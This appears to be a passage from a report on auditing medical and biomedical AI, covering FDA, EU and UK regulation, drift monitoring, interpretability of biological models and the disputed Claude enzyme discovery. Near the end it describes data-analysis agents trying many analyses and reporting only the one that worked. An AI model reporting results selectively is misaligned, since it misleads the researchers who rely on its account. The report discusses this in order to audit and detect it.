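| Safety | Expressing uncertainty | False confidence about disputed or outdated information |
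| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions, special groups of patients |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering and analysing information | Follow-up questions; settling on a diagnosis too early |
| Clinical proficiency | Calculation | Doses by weight or kidney function; unit conversions; implausible values |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Clarity for people with different levels of health literacy; coercive language; automation bias |
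| Generalisability | Consistency | Repeated runs, rewordings, changes in the order of inputs |
| Generalisability | Subgroup performance | Demographic groups, dialects, accents, literacy levels |
| Agents only | Acting over several steps | Safe planning, noticing a tool's errors, a human check before irreversible actions |

None of the ten elements specifically addresses what a model's outputs are based on, though some would detect a bad basis by its effects. For example, rewording questions would have shown that the X-ray model changed its answers with the formality of the question, but not which internal feature was behind the change. A chatbot could still follow a colleague's mistaken note without mentioning it, or cite a guideline it hadn't used, and do well on all ten elements if the test cases contained no misleading notes. FDA could add an element in which testers change the evidence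 a device cites and check whether its answer changes. This could close much of the gap without requiring white-box access.

FDA suggests that developers fix their methods and pass marks in advance. Graders, including language models, should be independent of both the device's company and the developer of its underlying model. Read strictly, this would prevent a company from grading a device with another model from the developer of the device's underlying model. FDA also warns that public benchmarks can leak into training data, become too easy, or represent patients poorly.

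In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) thinks that FDA should have discussed how to write requirements for software whose outputs vary. Device developers normally write down what a product must do and derive the pass marks from those requirements. Without them, a company could report scores on all ten elements even though nobody had decided which scores were good enough. Lenz also doubts that "benchmarking" and "clinical confirmation" are useful new names for what device engineers already call verification and validation.

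### Five kinds of clinical confirmation

Good benchmark scores may not carry over to a clinic, so FDA describes five ways to confirm them.

- Retrospective evaluation runs the device on inputs from past patients.
- In shadow deployment, the device processes live cases but staff don't see its outputs.
- In standardised patient interactions, trained actors play patients.
- In clinician adjudication, clinicians judge the device's outputs on real cases.
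- A prospective study follows patients while the device is in use, sometimes with random assignment.

The FDA doesn't expect a prospective study for every device. Innolitics presents the five methods in order of increasing rigour and patient exposure, but each also tests something different. Only the prospective study can show whether patients do better. Dutta and colleagues tested the sepsis model in a shadow deployment, so they couldn't show whether its alerts would help anyone. Shadow deployment works badly for a chatbot that interviews patients, because a hidden chatbot can't ask the questions that patients' replies depend on. Actors can reply to its questions, but they know which symptoms they are supposed to have.

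Many clinical questions have no single correct answer, so FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a qualified panel or with a median clinician. A device that matches the median clinician on average could still make dangerous errors that few clinicians would make, as the hip fracture model did when it missed an obvious break. FDA also asks whether testers should sometimes assess the clinician and the device as a team, and whether the right comparison might be the care patients would otherwise get, which could be a long wait for a specialist or no care at all. A mediocre device could pass this last comparison and still be worth having, but only where the alternative is that poor.

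### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring after

FDA also asks whether it should accept greater uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics argues strongly for this trade. A study before sale tests one version on one group of patients, months before launch, and can bankrupt a small company. Monitoring covers the versions patients use and catches failures nobody predicted. Innolitics has a commercial interest, since it prepares applications for companies that would save money.

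Testing a chatbot before sale can reveal dangerous advice before patients receive it. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice to one user in 200, a test of 300 realistic cases has a 78% chance of revealing at least one example (1 − 0.995³⁰⁰). A monthly review of 300 real conversations has the same chance, but if the chatbot has 50,000 users a month, about 250 of them will have received dangerous advice by the end of the first month.

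Monitoring after sale is better than testing before sale for catching problems that arise later, such as those an update introduces. For failures that a company could have found before sale, monitoring mainly moves the risk from the company to its users. Relying on monitoring in place of earlier testing is therefore easiest to defend when a device's errors do little harm and the FDA can act quickly on a bad result.

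FDA might not accept data collected after sale in place of missing evidence. Lenz notes that earlier FDA guidance allowed this for some gaps, but that in her firm's experience the agency was reluctant to do it.

### Responses to FDA

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to *GenAI*, a news report from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. Groups representing doctors and hospitals want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The American Medical Association calls for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation.

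Companies are more concerned about unpredictable demands. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but objects to turning the grid into a new classification system. The Chamber fears that small differences in how companies describe their products could lead to very different obligations, and that companies would then design products around the boundaries instead of the risks. It asks for objective criteria with worked examples. It also opposes treating software for patients as riskier by default, since a tool that collects points to discuss at the next appointment differs from one that tells a patient to change a dose today.

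The Chamber's other main objection is to the word "competency", which could suggest that a device has a general ability like a doctor's. It prefers tests of specific tasks under the intended conditions of use, with a report of where the device is and isn't reliable. This is close to what an audit does, and the findings would be easier to refute than a claim of general competence.

The same groups had already disagreed over monitoring. In earlier comments on real-world performance, patients wanted stronger reporting after devices were sold, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do the reporting, and device companies wanted FDA to rely on its existing rules, according to MedTech Dive. The American Hospital Association suggested that detailed monitoring plans could streamline clearance, according to 24x7. In January 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*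 (Al-Faruque, 2025) reported that the device industry group AdvaMed was satisfied with FDA's existing powers, while the American College of Radiology wanted updated pathways.

Since publishing the paper, FDA has made clear that it intends to issue formal guidance. Rick Abramson, who directs its digital health centre, told STAT to expect both broad guidance on generative AI and narrower documents on particular topics, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The guidance could take years. According to Covington, FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and the main guidance years later, and in the meantime policy emerged from decisions on individual products.

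That may happen again. In 2026 the FDA gave "breakthrough" status, which is meant to speed up development and review, to two products that draft chest X-ray reports for a radiologist to check. The status doesn't allow the products to be sold. But if the FDA authorises either one before issuing guidance, other companies will study that decision to learn what evidence is enough.

### Disclosure and accreditation in the United States

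Hospitals get some information about predictive tools through a separate federal rule. Since January 2025, vendors of certified health-record software have had to show users facts about the predictive tools they supply, including each tool's intended use, uses to avoid, training data, any external validation, performance measures, and plans for updates. For another company's tool, the vendor only has to provide a place to record the same facts. In December 2025 the health department proposed dropping the requirement as part of a plan to reduce regulation.

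The rule covers development and validation data in some detail, and users can learn whether inputs include a characteristic such as race. But it doesn't require an explanation of individual outputs. Disclosure also helps only if someone at the hospital reads it and can tell whether the training patients resemble the hospital's own.

Hospital accreditation provides even weaker evidence. The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, issued guidance on AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group. The guidance recommends that hospitals set up governance, assess risk and bias, monitor quality, and report safety events confidentially. It is voluntary, and a hospital could follow all of it without testing what any model's outputs depend on.

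### The European Union

The EU's AI Act classifies a medical device that uses AI as high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it before sale, as it does for most diagnostic software. The developer must give that body technical documentation and design the system so that users can interpret its outputs and use them appropriately. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and the foreseeable circumstances in which it may cause harm. They must also describe, "where applicable", any capabilities that help to explain its output, so a developer whose model has none could argue that this requirement does not apply.

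The Act requires developers to enable the people overseeing a system to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its outputs correctly, and override or stop it. Hospitals must assign this oversight to competent staff. The pneumonia trial by Jabbour and colleagues suggests that oversight is hard even for clinicians who are free to ignore the model. A developer that wants to show effective oversight should therefore measure how many wrong outputs clinicians catch, not just list the features that let them intervene.

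The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions about them, but only for AI uses on a particular list. The list includes the triage of emergency patients but not most diagnosis, so a patient whose scan a device misreads usually can't rely on this right. Where the right applies, the hospital has to explain the part that the AI system played and the main elements of the decision, but not the model's internal computation.

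Amendments in 2026 postponed the high-risk duties for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The full set of duties may not apply to medical devices even then, because in December 2025 the European Commission proposed applying most of them to these devices only through device law. In the meantime, companies must follow existing device law, which requires clinical evidence and surveillance after sale but has no specific rule on explaining an AI system's outputs.

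### The United Kingdom

The UK has no separate AI law for medicine. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates AI under its general rules for medical devices, so manufacturers must show that a product is safe and performs as intended, and higher-risk products need an outside assessment. Since June 2025, stricter rules in Great Britain have required manufacturers to collect safety data more actively after sale and report serious incidents sooner.

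In September 2025 the MHRA set up a national commission to recommend a framework for AI in health care. It also runs AI Airlock, a programme in which developers and regulators work through difficult questions using real products. Explaining outputs to clinicians was one topic of the programme's pilot. But neither the general rules nor the NHS safety standards require anyone to establish the basis of a model's outputs.

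### When to audit again

In the US, quality rules require a manufacturer to verify a device again when its design changes. Lenz points out that a generative device can drift without a distinct change. The FDA therefore suggests repeating the benchmarks both on a schedule and after events such as a model change. Independent clinicians could also review samples of real inputs and outputs, while staff track drift against preset limits.

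A hospital needs some of its own triggers for a new audit, because the manufacturer may not know about local changes. A new scanner, a new group of patients, or a different threshold can each undermine the last audit. So can a change in how staff use the output. For example, a score tested as a second opinion may be unsafe as a reason to cancel a scan.

Detecting drift is hardest when true diagnoses arrive late or never. A patient whom the model wrongly clears may go home, and the hospital may not hear of the disease for months. Staff can count how many patients the model flags without waiting for diagnoses, but the count is hard to interpret:

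share flagged = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

The table starts from a model with 90% sensitivity and specificity for a disease that affects 2% of patients, then changes one figure at a time.

| | Flagged per 1,000 patients | Missed cases per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 116 | 2 |
| Prevalence rises to 6.25% | 150 | 6 |
| Specificity falls to 86.5% | 150 | 2 |
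| Sensitivity falls to 50% | 108 | 10 |

If the number of patients the model flags each month rose from 116 to 150, the cause could be more disease or more false alarms, which call for opposite responses. The most dangerous change, an increase in missed patients, barely affects the count. With 1,000 patients a month, the number flagged would often vary by ten or so through chance alone, so nobody would notice a fall from 116 to 108, even if the model was missing five times as many patients with the disease.

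To detect missed cases, a hospital has to check some of the patients the model didn't flag. If it gave a definitive test to 1,000 of them, chosen at random, it would expect to find about two with the disease when sensitivity is 90% and about 11 when it is 50%. This is expensive, and unethical if the test is risky. Having specialists reread a random sample of cleared scans costs less, but they will overlook some of the same cases. Tracking how often doctors overrule the model costs even less, but it may miss a decline in the model's performance if doctors have come to trust it too much.

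### When the supplier changes the model

Many generative AI devices are built on another company's model, which that company can update without involving the device maker. Device makers often know little about such a model's training data or design, which makes it hard to attribute an error to the device itself, according to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026). FDA asks how manufacturers should detect and evaluate updates to these models. It is considering options that range from having the manufacturer record a change in its own files to requiring FDA's permission first. Manufacturers could also agree with FDA in advance on some changes and on the tests each new version must pass.

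The device maker's simplest protection is a contract that requires a fixed version of the model and notice before any update. In 2024, Innolitics proposed that device makers also check on the supplier by rerunning a fixed set of tests every night.

The device maker should compare the old and new versions case by case, because an update could correct 40 answers out of 1,000 and spoil 40 others, leaving accuracy unchanged. If most of the spoiled answers concerned children, a hospital that treats children would need to know. As with swaps of a patient's details, the device maker needs a baseline from repeated runs of the same version. Every test run sends the cases to the supplier's computers, and the supplier might train on them, so the device maker should keep a second set that it rarely uses.

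FDA is also considering letting the developer of an underlying model submit a confidential file once, which device makers could then cite with the developer's permission. The file could describe the model's architecture, the sources of its training data, its known failures in health care and the developer's commitments to announce updates. This would give FDA's reviewers information that the device maker may never see, and a hospital wouldn't automatically see it either. Submission would be voluntary, though, and FDA acknowledges that model developers have little incentive to disclose.

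### Who should audit

Provider groups are right that developers know most about their products, but that isn't the only knowledge an audit requires.

| | Developer | Hospital | Independent auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Training data, design and earlier failures | Local patients, equipment and habits | Testing methods; results from other products |
| Access | The whole model, unless another company supplies it; often few patient outcomes | Patient records and outcomes; usually only black-box access to the model | Whatever the developer and hospital allow |
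| Conflict of interest | A bad result can cost sales | It chose the product and may depend on it | It may want more work from whoever pays |

The first Epic sepsis model shows the problem with leaving the audit to the developer. Epic chose the definition of sepsis behind its own figures, and a hospital's researchers had to test the model against another. The developer also can't find out from its own data that a threshold fails at a particular hospital, as the hip fracture model's threshold did when the model was moved to Stanford. But small hospitals may not have the staff or enough patients to run such tests themselves.

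The FDA asks whether independent organisations could do part of the work, such as keeping test cases secret, running some of the tests, or grading answers. Secret cases would be especially useful, because a company can't tune its product to them. But a separate organisation isn't necessarily independent. In the EU, for example, manufacturers choose and pay the bodies that assess their devices. An auditor would have less reason to be lenient if a regulator or a group of hospitals chose it and its contract guaranteed the right to publish a bad result.

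Academic medical centres that build their own models combine two of these roles. They have the patients, the records and full access to the model, which makes a thorough audit possible, but the people checking the model may be colleagues of those who built it. EU device law has lighter rules for devices that a hospital makes and uses itself. The hospital must justify why no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs, and it can't pass the device to another organisation.

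Separate rules for academic centres elsewhere could set similar limits. Fewer checks before use are easier to justify when the builders can see every patient's outcome and withdraw the model the same day. That justification no longer applies once another hospital adopts the model. An outside team should also choose the test cases and grade the results, because the builders' access to the model doesn't remove their interest in its success.

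The audit work could be divided by what each party can check. Developers would test what the model depends on and disclose the results, independent auditors would repeat a sample of those tests on cases the developer hasn't seen, and each hospital would check the model's threshold and error rates on its own patients. For these checks to affect care, someone at the hospital also needs the authority to switch the model off.

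## Standards for biomedical research

Once other researchers have built on a false finding, a laboratory can't switch it off the way a hospital can switch off a faulty model. If a model wrongly names a gene as a cause of Alzheimer's disease, other groups may test drugs against that gene, enter the false link in databases, and train new models on those databases. An auditor of a research system therefore has to find out both whether an output is right and who has relied on it.

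Research can often tolerate more errors than clinical care because scientists can test an output before anyone's treatment depends on it. A model whose leads were wrong 19 times in 20 would be dangerous in a clinic, but a laboratory that can check 20 leads in a month might find it useful. The acceptable error rate depends on the kind of claim in the output and how much time and money it takes to check.

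| Output | What it claims | How to test it without the model |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | An idea is worth an experiment | Do the experiment |
| Biomarker | A measurement tracks the disease in new people | Measure it in fresh samples that staff handled alike |
| Drug target | Changing something in the body changes the disease | Change it in cells or animals, then in a trial |
| Data analysis | The data support a conclusion | Repeat the analysis, then collect new data |

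Researchers also have more reason than hospitals to ask why a model works, because the mechanism may be what they are looking for. Lee contrasts predicting an outcome from a patient's features with asking which features to change to improve the outcome. For example, a gene might be unusually active in Alzheimer's patients only because their brain cells are already dying. A model could correctly use that activity for diagnosis, but a drug that blocked the gene would not help the patients.

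Lee's group and its collaborators used a model of gene activity in brain tissue to identify mitochondrial complex I, part of the machinery that supplies cells with energy, as a possible influence on how well cells tolerate amyloid beta. This protein builds up in Alzheimer's disease. The collaborators then tested the idea in worms engineered to produce amyloid beta. Such an experiment provides evidence about complex I even if the explanation misdescribed the model. It is weaker evidence about people, since worms don't get Alzheimer's disease.

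### The FDA's approach to drug submissions

Drug companies also use AI to produce evidence for regulators. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* mentions more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023. In January 2025, FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* proposed a seven-step method for establishing the credibility of the models behind such evidence. FDA defines credibility as trust, based on evidence, in a model's performance for a particular context of use.

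The company first states the question the model will help answer. It then defines the context of use, which covers what the model does and what other evidence will help answer the question. Next it rates the model's risk, based on how much the model influences the answer and how serious a wrong decision would be. FDA gives two hypothetical examples.

| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which trial participants can go home after a dose instead of staying for 24 hours? | Does each vial contain the right volume? |
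| Other evidence | None | Staff measure a sample from every batch |
| Model's influence | High | Low |
| Consequence of a wrong decision | High: a life-threatening reaction at home | High: possible medication errors |
| Model risk | High | Medium |

FDA rates the consequence regardless of how the company uses the model. The maker of Drug B therefore lowers its risk rating by measuring vials rather than by arguing that the model is accurate. Covington notes that FDA's newer grid for generative AI devices is similar in concept.

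In the remaining steps, the company plans its credibility tests, carries them out, reports the results and any departures from the plan, and decides whether the model is adequate. FDA encourages companies to discuss the risk rating and the plan with the agency before testing.

### Choosing patients for a trial

A hypothetical company has a drug meant to slow Alzheimer's disease. About 20% of volunteers with mild memory problems will get clearly worse within 18 months. The company trains a model on blood tests and memory scores to pick out a group in which 40% will. If the drug cuts that to 30%, a trial with 712 people has an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

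The question is which volunteers are likely enough to get worse that the trial should include them. In this context of use, the model's score alone decides who is included, so its influence is high. The drug sometimes causes brain swelling, and people who would have stayed well take that risk with little prospect of benefit. Poor selection could also cause the trial to miss a useful drug. If the model did no better than chance, 20% of the placebo group and 15% of the treated group would decline, and the probability of detecting the difference would fall to about 42%. The company rates the risk of using the model as high.

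Selecting patients badly would weaken the trial and change which patients the result applies to. It wouldn't bias the comparison between drug and placebo, because the company randomises patients after selecting them.

For a high-risk model, FDA may ask for everything on its list, so the company would describe the model's inputs and design, explain how it collected and labelled the data, and test the model on independent data, such as another trial. If staff can overrule the model, the company should test the staff and the model together. Suppose the company decides beforehand that at least 36% of the people the model selects must decline. The model would fail if it selected 500 people from an earlier trial and only 155 of them had declined, or 31% (95% confidence interval 27% to 35%).

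FDA says a company can respond to such a result by adding other evidence to reduce the model's influence, testing more rigorously, adding training data, introducing controls, changing the modelling approach, or revising or giving up the context of use. In this case, the company might require a brain scan as well as a high score. It could also accept the weaker model and enrol about 1,030 people, assuming the drug still prevents a quarter of declines.

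The seven steps don't include an experiment to show what a model's outputs depend on. FDA acknowledges that people may struggle to understand how a model reaches its conclusions, but its remedy is to ask for a detailed account of how the company developed the model. The company's model might rely on how often people had visited a memory clinic, because those who worsen quickly go more often. It would then do well in trials that recruited from clinics and badly among volunteers who answered an advertisement. FDA also asks companies to explain why their test data suit the context of use, which could expose the problem if someone thought about recruitment. Changing the number of visits in the records and rerunning the model would test for it more directly.

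### What FDA and its European counterpart have agreed

FDA has not finalised the 2025 draft, more than a year after the comment period closed in April 2025 (Henderson, *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development*). In July 2026 FDA's drug centre added another AI document to its plans, on checking the software behind AI systems in drug manufacturing and clinical investigations, though it doesn't have to follow those plans (Eglovitch, 2026, *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*). Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reports that the commissioner who championed AI and the agency's chief AI officer have both left, which makes the timing harder to predict, although the acting commissioner calls AI a top priority.

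The FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) have agreed on ten short principles, set out in EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026). The principles share the draft's main ideas, including a clear context of use, testing in proportion to risk, and evaluation of the whole system with its human users. Developers should also consider "interpretability, explainability, and predictive performance", but the agencies set no minimum for any of these. Henderson describes the principles as non-binding.

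Neither the FDA draft nor the joint principles cover drug discovery, so a company can choose a target with a model that nobody has audited. This is partly defensible because the drug must still pass laboratory tests and trials, but those can't recover the money and years spent on a wrong target or reveal a good target that the model rejected. According to Henderson, EMA's own framework does cover discovery.

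FDA comes closer to asking about mechanism when a company wants to replace animal tests with newer methods, which include computer models. Under draft guidance from March 2026, FDA's considerations include whether the modelled physiology and mechanisms match the human biology relevant to the decision, according to National Law Review's *Beyond Animal Testing* (2026). A company could satisfy this for a simulation of how the liver breaks down a drug, because the simulation's equations describe the liver. For a neural network that predicts liver damage from a molecule's structure, someone would first have to find out what the network had learned.

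### Reading protein and DNA models

Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, points out that models trained on biological sequences are hard to interpret because neither their inputs nor their internal activity is in a language people understand. To help interpret these models, biologists have databases, built up over decades, that record what particular stretches of protein and DNA do.

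In 2024, Elana Simon and James Zou applied sparse autoencoders to ESM-2, a protein model from Meta, and found more than 2,000 features in a single layer that matched known annotations, such as binding sites. In 2025, researchers from the Arc Institute and Goodfire found features in Evo 2, a DNA model, that responded to the boundaries of genes' coding segments and to viral DNA inside bacterial genomes.

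These matches are more reliable than feature names generated by a language model, because biologists established the annotations independently. But they mostly show that a model has rediscovered what was already known. A feature that matches no annotation could be a discovery, an artefact of the autoencoder, or a quirk of the training data, and the database can't be used to tell which.

### The Alzheimer's classifier

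Goodfire and the biotechnology company Prima Mente tried to get a new finding from the internals of Prima Mente's model, Pleiades. Dying cells release short pieces of DNA, called cell-free DNA, into the blood. Pleiades processes these fragments together with their methylation, chemical tags that help control which genes are active. A classifier built on Pleiades estimates from a blood sample whether a person has Alzheimer's disease.

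Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how the team worked out what the classifier relied on. The data came from 81 people in an Oxford University study, about half of whom had been diagnosed with Alzheimer's. Probes showed that Pleiades encoded both methylation and fragment length. The team then trained a sparse autoencoder and used gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. The team had expected methylation to dominate, but nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine tracked fragment length.

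Gradients only estimate a feature's effect, and the published account doesn't describe removing the nine features and rerunning the classifier. The team instead built a simple, readable model from fragment lengths alone. It calculated seven measures of length in each of 354 regions of the genome, for 2,478 candidates, and kept the 11 that were selected in at least 90 of 100 random resamples of the training data. It built similar models from other measurements and tested them all on 25 people from a separate cohort, OPTIMA.

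| Measurements in the readable model | AUROC on 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Estimated cell types | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

Goodfire concludes that fragment length generalises better than the measurements earlier researchers had used. Fragment length did score higher, but the intervals overlap widely, and it could be only slightly better than guessing. The resampling is also a weak safeguard. With so many candidates, some will separate patients from healthy people by chance, and they will tend to do so again when the team resamples the same people. The new cohort is a better test of whether the result generalises, but it is very small.

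The readable model also serves a different purpose from the autoencoder. It suggests that fragment length contains information about the disease, a finding that would be useful even if Pleiades relied on something else.

GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, reports much higher figures for Pleiades itself, with an 89% success rate in detecting early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease and 97% when combined with protein markers. A success rate doesn't separate missed cases from false alarms or show whether the signal comes from the disease.

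### Disease or sample handling

Goodfire's readable model associates short DNA fragments with Alzheimer's, but fragment length could be a shortcut that reflects sample handling rather than disease. When blood stands for hours before processing, white blood cells burst and release long pieces of DNA. Suppose 150 of every 1,000 fragments are short in everyone, but the healthy volunteers' tubes waited longer and gained 200 long fragments for every original 1,000. The volunteers' share of short fragments would fall from 15% to 12.5%, and the patients would appear to have unusually short DNA.

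Nothing shows that this happened, and the team took some precautions, matching patients and controls by age and sex and ranking the measurements within each person. Ranking cancels any change that affects all regions equally, but not one that affects some regions more than others.

The OPTIMA result is evidence that the signal is not a quirk of one batch of samples. It is weaker evidence that the signal does not come from a general difference in how clinics treat patients and volunteers, especially since OPTIMA is also an Oxford project. The combined model scored only 0.51 on a Parkinson's dataset, which suggests that the signal is not a general sign of brain disease. That score would also be evidence against a handling effect if staff had treated the Parkinson's samples like the Alzheimer's ones.

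Goodfire acknowledges that its methods show which features drive a prediction, not whether those features reflect biology or data collection, and says that validation in larger cohorts is under way. A larger cohort won't answer that question if it repeats the same difference in handling. A cheaper first test would be to draw two tubes from each person, process one immediately and the other after several hours, and compare the scores. Researchers could then sequence patients and controls in the same batches, with staff who don't know which is which. If the signal remained, they would still need laboratory experiments to learn why Alzheimer's shortens DNA fragments.

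### The enzyme dispute

A research result can be true even if the account of how someone found it is false. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced that Claude had found the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for gene editing.

About 950 Claude agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. They identified more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and picked 20 for closer study. One agent found short repeated sequences beside two genes in viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic calls the system ART and doesn't know what the system does. Anthropic's first experiments suggest that it might be programmable, as CRISPR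 is, but other scientists have not reviewed the results.

Days later, a University of Copenhagen scientist said that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched its work (The Irish Times, *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). The timing alone doesn't show that Claude used the team's work, since two groups searching the same public data can find the same thing. Anthropic's chief executive has said that a Stanford team independently described a comparable but distinct system.

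Each possible route to the result would leave different evidence.

| How Claude could have reached the result | What an auditor would examine |
|---|---|
| It found the pattern in the DNA database | A repeat of the search by a model whose training ended before the team shared its work |
| It learned about the system in training | The training data, and the dates and settings of the team's conversations |
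| It read about the system during the search | Logs of every document and web page the agents opened |
| The scientists' instructions pointed towards it | The complete instructions, including earlier attempts |

If the older model found the system again, that would be good evidence that the team's work wasn't necessary. If it failed, the auditor would learn less, because the older model might simply be weaker. Most of the records are Anthropic's, and the search alone involved about 20,000 agent-hours, so an auditor would have to search the logs by computer. The Copenhagen team could supply its own conversations.

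The repeats are in the viral DNA regardless of who noticed them first. The dispute affects who deserves credit and whether the episode is evidence that AI can make discoveries by itself. To judge the claim about AI, an auditor would also want to know what became of the other 19 leads.

### Agents that analyse data

Other agents analyse patient data. The Picower Institute at MIT describes FINGERPRINT, which pairs a model of Alzheimer's risk with agents that automatically analyse genetic, protein and other data. Biomni-AD, another Alzheimer's tool, performs normally slow research tasks in minutes and more accurately than general AI models, according to its funder in the AD Data Initiative's *Alzheimer's Disease Data Initiative Doubles $1M Prize Competition*.

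Claims of improved accuracy need a baseline. The model behind FINGERPRINT supposedly makes early diagnosis "4× more accurate". If the older method was right more than a quarter of the time, this figure can't refer to the share of correct diagnoses, because four times that share would exceed 100%.

To reproduce an agent's result, an auditor needs the exact data files, the reasons for excluding any records, and all the code with its software versions and random seeds. The auditor also needs the agent's instructions and model version. The EMA and FDA ask for much of this in their documentation principle, which covers data sources, processing steps and analytical decisions.

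An agent's decisions are the easiest part of its analysis to lose. It can try dozens of ways to define a disease or adjust for age, then report only the one that worked. If it runs 20 independent tests on noise, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, it has a 64% chance of at least one false positive (1 − 0.95²⁰). A log must therefore include the analyses the agent abandoned and show which choices it made after seeing the results.

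Rerunning the saved code shows whether the reported number follows from the data, but the auditor has to start the agent afresh several times to see whether it would make the same choices again. If only six of ten runs find a link between a protein and memory loss, a paper that reports just one of those six is misleading, even though its code works.

Published error rates go out of date quickly. In March 2025, FutureHouse, a research organisation, and its partners released BixBench, a set of nearly 300 questions about real biological datasets. Agents using GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the leading models, answered only about 17% correctly when they had to produce their own answers. Those models are several generations old, so the figure is a poor guide to current agents. A benchmark score also combines different kinds of error, and a laboratory may care much more about false discoveries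 than about missed ones.

A laboratory can measure how often an agent makes false discoveries on the laboratory's own data by shuffling the diagnoses among the patients, which destroys any real link between the measurements and the disease. The laboratory then asks the agent to find biomarkers in 20 shuffled datasets. If the agent reports a convincing biomarker in six of them, it makes false discoveries in about 30% of such datasets, with a 95% confidence interval of 12% to 54%. The laboratory should also plant a known effect in some datasets, because an agent that never reports anything would pass the first test.
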